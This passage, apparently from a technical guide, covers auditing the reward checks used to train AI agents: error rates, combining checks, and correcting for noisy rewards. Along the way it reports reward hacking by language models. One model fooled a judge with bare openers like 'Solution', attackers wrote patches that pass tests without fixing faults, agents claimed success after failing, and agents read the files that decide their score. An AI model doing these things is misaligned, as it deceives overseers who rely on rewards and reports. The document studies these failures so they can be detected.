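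Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then independently reviewed all the cases where the models disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed. The agent had in fact succeeded in 16 of the 150 attempts (10.7%), including 5 of 23 on WebArena and 8 of 57 on OSWorld. The reviews found no such errors in the 24 attempts on WorkArena, where programs inspect specific records in business software.

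These percentages are shares of the rejected attempts, so they don't give the false negative rate. If OSWorld's scripts never accept a failure and 14% of their rejections are wrong, their TPR is about 0.83 when they accept 40% of all attempts and about 0.44 when they accept only 10%. A single agreement figure doesn't give the error rates either. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 desktop attempts, but a designer can't tell from this in how many of the 13 disagreements the judge would have rewarded a failure.

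Rosset and colleagues report the two error rates separately for three judges, using human labels on two sets of web attempts. WebVoyager's judge looks at the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects relevant screenshots and reads the list of actions. Rosset and colleagues' own judge, the Universal Verifier, writes a marking scheme from the task description before it sees the attempt, then looks for the screenshots relevant to each criterion.

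| Judge and model | TPR, FPR and J on 140 attempts | TPR, FPR and J on 106 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.76, 0.45, 0.31 | 0.88, 0.60, 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.46 | 0.82, 0.28, 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.67, 0.22, 0.45 | 0.88, 0.40, 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43, 0.07, 0.36 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.68, 0.01, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.08, 0.61 |

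With a stronger model, both older judges accepted fewer failures but also fewer successes, and WebJudge's J fell on both sets. The Universal Verifier did best on both, but its developers refined it using the set of 140 attempts, so its results on the other set are probably more reliable. If 5% of attempts succeed, about 78% of its rewards go to successful attempts at the first set's FPR of 0.01, but only 31% do at the second set's 0.08.

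All these figures depend on what the labellers count as success. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 attempts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. A designer should read the labellers' instructions before comparing error rates from different papers.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. Yang and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of desktop attempts, and the percentages they report are consistent with 47 true successes. Given all the screenshots, their model judge accepted 29 of these successes and 25 failures. When it was also given the agent's responses, it accepted 35 successes and 44 failures, because agents sometimes claimed success after failing. Agents trained with the judge that read the responses completed 24.0% of the test tasks, compared with 25.6% for agents trained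 with the judge that did not. The difference is small, but the rise in false positives is enough reason to withhold the agent's claims from the judge.

### Combining two checks

Suppose the agent that renames files has a landmark check with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and a screenshot judge with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. Suppose also that the two make errors independently, both among attempts that succeed and among attempts that fail. The last column assumes that 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed.

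| Rule | TPR | FPR | J | Deserved rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark check alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 45 of 330 (14%) |
| Screenshot judge alone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40 of 230 (17%) |
| Require both | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.66 | 36 of 93 (39%) |
| Accept either | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 | 0.54 | 49 of 467 (10%) |

Requiring both checks loses some successes but removes most of the false rewards. Accepting a pass on either one catches nearly every success, but J is lower than for either check alone. When both are required, the designer can run the landmark check first, so the judge examines only the 330 attempts that pass it. This cuts the cost of judging by two thirds without changing which attempts are rewarded.

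Requiring an attempt to meet several necessary conditions rejects more failures than requiring only one, and never rejects a success. When each condition is sufficient, accepting an attempt that meets any of them recognizes more successes without accepting a failure. For example, a designer with one script that checks attempts made through the graphical interface and another for the command line should accept an attempt that passes either script, provided each really is sufficient.

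The gain from requiring both checks depends heavily on independence. Suppose the agent opens the Reports folder, types "final.txt" into the name field and never presses Enter. The folder is open and the new name is on the screen, so both checks accept the attempt. Let a tenth of all failures be like this, with independent errors on the rest. For the overall FPRs to stay at 0.3 and 0.2, the landmark check must accept 22% of the remaining failures and the judge 11%. Requiring both then gives an FPR of

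0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 × 0.111 ≈ 0.12

This is twice the rate under independence. With the TPR still at 0.72, J falls to 0.60, which is no better than using one check. If the landmark check also passes every failure that the judge passes, the combined FPR is 0.2 and J is 0.52, which is worse than using one check.

When the same model judges an attempt several times, its verdicts tend to share errors. Yang and colleagues gave a reward only if all four verdicts from their judge were positive. A single verdict accepted about 62% of successes. If the verdicts were independent, all four would accept only 14% of successes (0.617⁴), but the unanimous vote accepted 51%. Requiring unanimity reduced the number of accepted successes from 29 to 24, out of 47, and the number of accepted failures from 25 to 15. The vote was still useful, and the trained agent's success rate on the test tasks rose from 25.6%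 to 27.2%. But more votes from the same model on the same screenshots would probably not catch many of the remaining 15 failures.

Checks that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. A program that reads the folder's contents would reject the attempt with the unconfirmed name, but a second look at the screenshot might not. *Fara-1.5* (2026) uses three checks that cover different requirements to filter attempts by computer-use agents. One tests whether the agent completed the task, another whether it worked efficiently, and the third whether it consulted the user before steps that needed approval.

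### A table for choosing

The starting point depends on what the designer can observe and how many tasks need a check.

| What is available | Check to start with | Error to look for first | What to combine it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labels, error messages or changes in the state | Object presence, valid commands or state change | Failures that pass | Another necessary condition, requiring both |
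| A reference call or a marked element for each step | A match with the reference | Correct steps that differ from it | Other acceptable references, accepting any |
| A stage that nearly every good attempt goes through | A landmark check | Attempts that stop at the landmark | A check of the final state, requiring both |
| A readable final state and a manageable number of tasks | A script for each task | Successes by another route | Scripts for the other routes, accepting any |
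| Many varied tasks and no practical way to script them | A model judge that sees the whole attempt but not the agent's claims | Failures that look like successes | A cheap necessary condition first, then evidence of another kind |

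## Measuring a check's errors before and during training

A check's published error rates were measured on particular agents and tasks. Another agent makes different mistakes, so the same check may accept more of its failures or reject more of its successes. A designer can use a few hundred attempts labeled as successes or failures to measure the rates for the agent that is about to be trained.

### The audit

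To start the audit, the designer runs the starting policy on the training tasks and applies the check to every attempt. The designer then draws one random sample from the accepted attempts and another from the rejected ones. A labeller uses a costly but trusted method to determine what happened in each sampled attempt. For the file-renaming task, a person could open the folder and inspect the file. The labeller shouldn't see the check's verdict, since it could bias close calls.

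Suppose the check accepts 2,000 of 10,000 attempts. The designer labels 200 accepted and 200 rejected attempts, and scales each result up to the size of its group:

| Group | True successes among 200 labels | Estimated true successes | Estimated true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (2,000) | 120 (60%) | 1,200 | 800 |
| Rejected (8,000) | 4 (2%) | 160 | 7,840 |

The rates follow from the last two columns:

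TPR = 1,200 / (1,200 + 160) ≈ 88%

FPR = 800 / (800 + 7,840) ≈ 9%

The check has a Youden's index of 0.79, higher than any of the web judges Rosset and colleagues compared. Even so, 40% of the rewards go to failed attempts, because the agent fails more than six times as often as it succeeds.

The scaling step is easy to forget. Without it, the 400 labels would give a TPR of 120 out of 124, or 97%, and an FPR of 80 out of 276, or 29%. Both figures are too high because the designer labelled a tenth of the accepted attempts but only a fortieth of the rejected ones.

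Labelling only the attempts a check accepts, or only those it rejects, leaves one kind of error unmeasured. *RoboBugBench* (2026) describes this problem in SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults in which hidden tests determine whether an agent's repair is accepted. For a revised version, 93 annotators reviewed 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, but they looked only for tests that reject valid repairs. Later studies looked for wrong repairs that pass, and one found that 29.6% of the accepted repairs behaved differently from the reference repair.

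The overall pass rate can't replace the labels either, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers repaired the tests for 135 programming tasks and regraded 1,890 stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 programs, or 9%, but 83 went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so the number of passes rose by only four.

### How precise the estimates are

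A check may still make mistakes even if a sample of its verdicts contains none. If 3% of the verdicts in a group were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no wrong verdicts about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Finding no mistakes in 100 labels therefore only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3%. Among 8,000 rejections, 3% is 240 missed successes, so the TPR in the example could be as low as 83% even though the estimate from the sample was 100%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 labels, again with no mistakes found.

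The estimate from four successes among 200 rejections is also imprecise. The 95% interval for the share of successes runs from about 0.5% to 5%, or from 44 to 400 missed successes, so the TPR could be between 75% and 96%. The FPR estimate is much more precise, at 8% to 11%. Each labelled rejection represents 40 attempts, compared with 10 for each labelled acceptance, so a designer who needs a more precise TPR estimate should label more rejections. If 16 of 800 labelled rejections were successes, the TPR range would narrow to between 82% and 93%.

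Very small audits can find serious faults, but they give only a rough estimate of how common the faults are. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 20 randomly chosen agent tasks. One had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. One in 20 is 5%, but that result is compatible with a true rate of wrong expected answers from 0.1% to 25%.

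Attempts at the same task often share an error, so ten labels from one task are less informative than one label from each of ten tasks. The intervals above assume independent attempts, so they will be too narrow if most of the labels come from a few tasks.

The trusted labels can also be wrong, and this matters most among the rejections, where true successes are rare. A labeller who mistakes 2% of failures for successes would report about four successes in a sample of 200 rejected attempts that contained none. A second person should therefore review every rejected attempt that the first labelled a success, which in this example means only about four attempts.

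### Error rates in checks used for training

Gupta and Joshi's figure, that 38.5% of the answers a mathematics checker rejected were correct, comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a language model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each, and kept the properly formatted answers that a widely used rule-based checker rejected. Two other language models marked these again, and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. When they reviewed 200 of those answers by hand, they found one mistake.

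The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the false negative rate, despite the wording of the paper's abstract. If the checker had correctly accepted 700,000 of the roughly one million answers, its false negative rate would be 11%, because it would have rejected 87,000 of 787,000 correct answers. The audit covered only rejections, so it also doesn't provide a false positive rate.

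Xu and colleagues then used the checker to train two models on 5,000 hard problems. On average, about 20% of all attempts were correct answers that the checker rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts on half of the problems, but only 35% of the problems actually had no correct attempt. The researchers had chosen problems that the checker seldom marked as solved, which probably raised the error rate, because a problem looks hard when the checker rejects many correct answers to it.

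Checkers that use a language model can have very different weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a model with rewards from such a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, when the trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted even though it was given the reference answer.

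They then gave ten empty responses of this kind, including a blank space and a colon, to judges on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. In the worst case, a judge based on LLaMA3-70B accepted a blank space as the answer to 95.1% of a set of competition problems. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates for current judges may be very different.

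An ordinary audit would have missed the problem. On 500 normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The starting policy rarely answers with a bare "Solution", so a random sample of its attempts is unlikely to contain one. A designer should therefore also run the check on attempts that are certain to be failures, such as an empty answer, an agent that stops immediately or, for the renaming task, a blank file called final.txt. These attempts need no labels, but they should be left out of the FPR calculation because the policy didn't produce them.

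Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, searched for such failures in software tests by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, try to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the fault. By Rajan's revised count, the model succeeded on 11 of the 49 audited SWE-bench tasks (22.4%). The first version of the paper reported 28.6%, but in three tasks the only passing patches counted as wrong were correct fixes. Other papers still cite a range of 25% to 28.5% for the two collections the first version covered.

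The result also depends on the attacking model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 the share rose to 57.8%, or 32.0% when that model couldn't see part of the correct fix. All these figures count tasks whose tests a determined attacker can pass without solving the task, so they don't show how often an ordinary agent is rewarded for a failure.

Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, whose developers had kept the patches because they passed their tests. The measured error rate depends mostly on what counts as a failure. Of these patches, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on an input described in the task. Many of those differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. No person labelled the patches, but a language model that reviewed the differences judged only 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. The share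 rises to 10.5% when it includes every patch that either this model or a second one judged wrong.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks made for training. Language models proposed possible errors, and the researchers counted only those they confirmed by running code. A false negative required an alternative fix that the tests rejected, and a false positive required an input on which an accepted patch broke something that had worked before.

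Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. One task asked for a warning that a feature was being withdrawn, and the hidden test required the original developers' exact wording, which the task never mentioned. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26.1% were false positives. Two authors checked 15 of these by hand, and one confirmed 10 and the other 12, so the figure may be somewhat high, although it excludes patches that broke nothing but fixed only part of the fault.

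The wrong rejections were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. A test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved, but in only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop tasks with no successes, but this helps less than it seems to. Those tasks gave almost no learning signal, because every attempt got the same reward. After Zhang and colleagues dropped them, about a fifth of the groups of attempts that did give a signal still came from tasks with faulty tests.

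Removing or repairing the faulty tasks worked better. On two sets of new tasks, agents trained on the audited tasks had success rates 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher than agents trained on original tasks matched in number and difficulty. Dropping the unsolved tasks produced no such gain on average. Each result is the mean of three runs, and on both sets of new tasks, the scores of runs trained on the original tasks overlapped with those of runs trained on the audited ones.

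### An experiment with leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, preprint, July 2026) tested how naturally occurring false positives affect training. Zhang, the paper's only author, did not take part in the SWE-Gym audit. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main predictions and statistical tests before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write short Python programs, using group-relative training on 250 tasks. In one version, a program earned a reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests instead. Everything else was the same, and each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang then scored the trained models on 292 new tasks, using the larger test sets for both versions.

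Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger set. This audit needed no human labels because the larger set stood in for true success. It was a good guide to which tasks would later produce false rewards. The rank correlation between a task's share in the audit and its share during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and controlling for task difficulty barely changed it. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewards went to programs that failed the larger test set, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks.

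Sixteen samples per task weren't always enough to reveal false positives. Across the three models Zhang tested, three tasks showed no false positives in the audit, but more than half of the rewards they later gave went to false positives. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these tasks only one to four times in sixteen attempts. Even when none of four passes is a false positive, the true share of false positives among passes could be as high as 60%.

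The larger test sets also wrongly failed some programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed these tests and confirmed a real bug in 47.57%. Others were correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected, or had failed only on inputs that the task didn't allow. The first classification rules had put the share of real bugs at 68.84%, but this fell as Zhang recognised more of these cases. Because the errors cluster in particular tasks, the 95% interval for the final figure runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. Treating the programs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow range of about 46% to 49%.

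The leaky tests raised the measured reward during training by 8.37 percentage points but made little difference to performance on new tasks. The model trained on the larger test sets scored 0.20 points higher on those tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any gap below 1.5 points. That limit is generous because training improved both models by only about 2 points. Even a gap of 0.75 points would be about a third of the total gain.

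Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests. About 15% of rewards went to false positives throughout training, and the untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave similar results, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 and real bugs in 45% and 63% of the rewarded false positives. Neither showed an increase in false rewards when Zhang trained them for twice as long, although for one model the comparison could easily have missed a rise of four points.

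These results apply to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and short runs. A more capable agent on longer tasks has more ways to find a weakness in the check and more time to exploit it. According to the paper, language models wrote the code and drafted the text, while Zhang approved the design and ruled on individual tasks. Independent replication would therefore be especially valuable.

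Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model with 9 billion parameters. They added tests to 143 of their 512 audited training tasks, and these tests caught about a quarter of the false positives. The measured reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points, but performance on new tasks showed no detectable change. When they applied the added tests to patches from the earlier runs, the reward fell by about the same amount, so the two agents behaved almost identically. Results on the new tasks can't show whether the added tests reduced the number of wrong patches, because the new tasks' own tests also accept some wrong patches.

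Both experiments show that measured reward can't be used to compare checks. A stricter check normally lowers the reward at first, even if the agent hasn't changed. The comparison has to use true success, or the best available substitute for it, on tasks outside the training set.

### Repeating the audit during training

Training changes the policy's attempts, so the TPR and FPR can change even if the check stays the same. The judge that accepted "Solution" had this weakness from the start of training, but it did little harm until the agent began to answer that way.

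The first audit gives a prediction that later ones can test. If s is the share of attempts that truly succeed, the share that passes the check is

pass rate = TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

Suppose the pass rate in the worked example rises from 20% to 50%. If the error rates are unchanged, true success should have risen from 13.6% to about 52%. The designer draws another 10,000 attempts, labels 200 from each group again, and gets this result:

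| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| True successes in 200 labelled passes | 120 | 100 |
| True successes in 200 labelled rejections | 4 | 4 |
| Estimated true success | 13.6% | 26% |
| TPR | 88% | 96% |
| FPR | 9% | 34% |
| Youden's index | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The agent has improved by only about a third as much as predicted. The false positive rate has more than tripled, but the share of rewards that go to real successes has fallen only from 60% to 50%, because real successes have also become more common.

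False negatives need the same attention. By the end of the runs by Xu and colleagues, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer to about half of the training problems. This count is cumulative, so it doesn't prove that the checker was getting worse. A second, more careful checker can re-examine a random sample of the rejections during training, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

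Between audits, automatic monitoring can show where to look. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes reviews every one to three days across 147 environments, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 attempts. Programs searched the records for signs such as an agent reading the files that decide its score. They also looked for large clusters of attempts with identical scores, which usually meant that a constant answer earned a fixed reward. For the three best attempts in each environment, the researchers reconstructed what the agent produced and checked what it actually did.

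The clearest warning sign is a measured reward that keeps rising while audited success stays level or falls. Another is that nearly every attempt passes. The agent may have mastered the tasks, or the check may now accept almost anything it does, and labelling the accepted attempts will show which. A sudden drop in answer length, or a task the agent never solves, is also a reason to read some of the answers. But a check can be faulty even when the curves look normal. In Zhang's experiment, the false rewards were present from the first step, so no curve changed in a way that would have revealed them.

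### Repairing the check, adding labels or stopping

If the wrong verdicts have a recognisable cause, the designer can repair the check and run the new version on all the labelled attempts, whose true outcomes haven't changed. This shows whether the repair fixes the old errors and whether it creates new ones. Because the designer has adjusted the check to these attempts, the final estimate of its error rates needs a fresh sample.

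A repaired check needs to be tested on true successes. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. In another case, a model judge rated seven of eight vulnerable tasks as fixed by a set of repairs, but running the tests confirmed only one. Sometimes changing the instructions is better than changing the check. Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to task descriptions, and in one case a single extra sentence raised the untrained model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts.

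Repairing a whole collection of tasks can take a lot of work. Rajan reports that for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of 731 coding tasks, engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of them. Afterward, Rajan still found a wrong patch that passed in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Starting with the tasks that produce the most false rewards helps. In Zhang's study, 18 of the 250 tasks accounted for about half of the false rewards.

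Model judges can also be fixed. Zhao and colleagues trained one on 20,000 additional examples of answers cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. Its average false positive rate on the ten empty responses fell to 0.1%, and its agreement with people on ordinary answers stayed high. For some judges, leaving the question out of the prompt worked nearly as well on mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

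When an audit is too imprecise to support a decision, the right response is to collect more labels. If the TPR could be anywhere from 75% to 96%, the check could be leaving as few as 4% of successes unrewarded or as many as 25%. Labeling a few hundred more rejected attempts takes less work than rebuilding a check that may be good enough.

The designer should stop the run if the false positive rate is climbing and the cause is unclear, or if Youden's index is approaching zero. Stopping also loses little when nearly every attempt passes, because group-relative training then provides almost no learning signal. Training can resume from the last saved version of the agent that did well in an audit, which is often not the most recent one. When Zhang and colleagues trained on unaudited tasks, average success on 100 separate development tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step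 80.

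## What random errors do to learning, and how to correct for them

An audit gives the designer a check's true positive and false positive rates. If the errors are random, these two rates are enough to predict whether training will make true success more common, and roughly how quickly.

### The direction of learning

Let r* be 1 if an attempt truly succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let r be the reward that the check gives. A success earns a reward with probability TPR, and a failure earns one with probability FPR. One formula gives the average reward in both cases:

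average r = J × r* + FPR

For a failure, the formula gives FPR. For a success, it gives J + FPR, which equals TPR because J is TPR minus FPR.

A policy that succeeds in a share s of its attempts therefore has an average reward of J × s + FPR. In the first worked example, the check has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3, so J is 0.5, and the agent succeeds 5% of the time. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.325, which matches the 325 rewards in 1,000 attempts.

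Training changes the policy in the direction that raises this average. The FPR term is the same whatever the agent does, so only J × s affects that direction. If J is positive, raising the true success rate also raises the average reward, so the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect check but is only J times as large. If J is zero, the average update is zero. If J is negative, the average reward rises as true success falls, so training makes the agent worse.

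This argument holds only for random errors. Cai and colleagues show that other errors add a term to the update, the covariance between the check's verdicts and the agent's choices among equally successful attempts. If a check tends to accept long answers, for example, this term makes long answers more common even if they are correct no more often than short ones.

The argument also applies to each task separately. A check with an average J of 0.5 can still have a negative J on some tasks, as the object-match check did when it rewarded the agent for leaving the Folder Options window open.

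### The speed of learning

Group-relative training also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, and the check's errors change that too. Rad and colleagues calculate the difference between the average advantage of a success and that of a failure:

gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the pass rate, J × s + FPR, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the worked example, q is 0.325 and σ is 0.468, so the gap is 0.5 / 0.468, or about 1.07. A perfect check would pass 5% of attempts, giving a σ of 0.218 and a gap of 4.59, so learning starts at about 23% of the speed it would with a perfect check.

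| True success | Gap with this check | Gap with a perfect check | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.07 | 4.59 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.01 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 95% | 1.20 | 4.59 | 26% |

J alone would cut the speed to 50%. The rest of the slowdown at 5% comes from the larger standard deviation. With a perfect check, nearly every reward is zero, so a rare success is many standard deviations above the average. False positives increase the standard deviation, which makes the same success less unusual by that measure.

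The formula assumes that each group is large enough for its average and spread to match the true values. For smaller groups, 1/σ becomes the average standard deviation within a group divided by q(1 − q). With groups of eight and 5% success, the gap is 0.97 for the check with errors and 2.47 for the perfect check, so learning starts at 39% of the clean speed. The perfect check loses part of its advantage because about two thirds of its groups contain no reward.

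Rad and colleagues then use the gap to describe how the share of failed attempts, p, changes during training:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. The update to the log-odds contains it once, as in the two-choice policy that chose whether to click OK. It appears again because a given change in log-odds changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%. Learning is therefore slow both when the agent almost always fails and when it almost always succeeds.

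In this equation, p falls towards zero when J is positive and rises towards one when J is negative. When J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, though it still drifts randomly in a real training run.

Rad and colleagues suggest that training time grows by a factor of 1/J, so a J of 0.5 would double it. That leaves out the change in σ. By their equation, going from 5% to 50% success in the worked example takes about 2.9 times as many updates as with a perfect check. False negatives also slow the final stage. Doubling an already long training run cuts the remaining failures to about a quarter if the check never misses a success, but only halves them if it misses some.

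When J is positive, the equation takes the agent to the same endpoint as a perfect check would, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". This holds only if training can continue long enough and nothing else influences the policy. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from where it started. The agent then stops improving when the penalty offsets the effect of the reward, and this happens at a lower success rate if errors in the check weaken that effect. In the two-outcome version of the equation, a penalty that would hold an agent at 92% success with a perfect check would hold it at about 75% with the check in the worked example.

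### A test on programming tasks

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, on 10,239 Python tasks. They counted passing a task's tests as true success, and flipped the verdicts at random to produce checks with known error rates. Each run lasted 1,410 updates, with groups of eight attempts and no KL penalty. The table gives the average of five runs on 594 separate tasks, of which the untrained model solved about 12.8%.

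| J | TPR | FPR | Tasks solved after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, and the predicted speeds are also roughly right. If every task started at 12.8% success, the gap for groups of eight implies that training with the three noisy checks that have a positive J would run at 61%, 33% and 27% of the clean speed. The actual gains were about 73%, 40% and 23% of the clean gain. This agreement is closer than expected from such a simple model, since real tasks differ widely in difficulty.

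At a J of 0.3, the check whose only errors were missed successes did better than the one whose only errors were accepted failures. The standard deviation explains this too, because when most attempts fail, a high FPR adds many undeserved rewards and makes the true successes stand out less. The equation predicts that the order would reverse late in training, when missed successes become the main source of noise, but these agents were still failing more than 80% of the time.

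The result for a J of −0.1 is harder to explain. The equation predicts a slow decline, at less than a tenth of the speed of clean learning, but the agent lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that deteriorating agents may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these answers no reward, which would add false negatives and push J down further.

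Accuracy was still rising in every run with a positive J when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean training reach the same endpoint. If the computing budget is fixed, an agent that learns more slowly will be worse when training ends.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections that use the check's measured error rates. The backward correction reverses the formula for the average reward by subtracting the FPR and dividing by J:

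corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.3 and a J of 0.5, an accepted attempt gets a corrected reward of (1 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 1.4, and a rejected one gets −0.6. A true success is accepted 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. A failure averages 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. A perfect check would give the same averages.

Individual rewards are still wrong, and the correction makes them more extreme. The difference in reward between an accepted and a rejected attempt is now 2 instead of 1, and at a J of 0.1 it would be 10. The correction therefore becomes unstable when J is small or when the designer underestimates J. It also requires both error rates.

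The forward correction needs only the false negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR. It multiplies each attempt's update by

FNR if the check accepts the attempt, and FNR − 1 if the check rejects it.

With an FNR of 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A success gets an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so on average it causes no change. A failure gets an average weight of 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5, which is −J. The agent therefore learns by making failures less likely, which makes successes more likely because the probabilities of all possible attempts add up to one. The FPR affects the speed of learning but not its direction, so the designer doesn't need to know it.

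The designer can't apply either correction by changing the rewards and then running ordinary group-relative training. In the earlier group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The backward correction changes the rewards to 1.4, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Subtracting their mean of −0.1 leaves 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and dividing by their standard deviation of about 0.87 gives the original advantages again.

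Normalizing rewards within a group cancels the correction whenever the group has mixed verdicts. Subtracting the FPR from each reward lowers the mean by the same amount, and dividing by J scales each reward's distance from the mean and the standard deviation equally. The forward weights have the same problem because they are the original rewards minus a constant.

Cai and colleagues therefore replace the group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing number. For the backward correction, they compare each attempt's corrected reward with the average of the others in its group. For the forward correction, they use the weights without subtracting a group average, so the policy still updates when the check rejects every attempt in a group, unlike in ordinary group-relative training.

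### Estimating missed successes during training

The forward correction needs an up-to-date FNR, which Cai and colleagues estimate through appeals. They send a random 10% of the rejected answers to a second checker, a small language model called TinyV. If TinyV overturns 10 rejections, they estimate that the whole batch contains about 100. The false negative rate is then

estimated missed successes / (estimated missed successes + accepted attempts)

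If the original check accepted 400 attempts, the estimate is 100 / 500, or 20%. Each new estimate gets a weight of 10% when combined with earlier ones, so a single unusual batch has little effect.

This formula treats every accepted attempt as a true success, which is reasonable for a strict mathematics checker but not for a loose check. In the worked example, the check misses 10 successes and accepts 325 attempts, of which only 40 are successes. Even with a perfect second checker, the appeals formula would give an FNR of 10 / 335, or about 3%, when the true FNR is 20%. For such a check, the designer should use the labelled audit instead.

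### Results of the corrections

The table below shows average first-attempt scores, in per cent, on six mathematics tests. The rule-based checker compared final answers with a key, and its errors occurred naturally. In the last two columns, TinyV rechecked some of the rejected answers, but only the last column includes the forward correction.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | With appeals | With appeals and correction |
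|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with the uncorrected checker. Appeals alone lowered scores for three of the four models, so the gain didn't come simply from accepting correct answers that the checker had rejected. The gain was less consistent when each model had eight attempts per problem, with two models doing better than with the uncorrected checker and two doing slightly worse.

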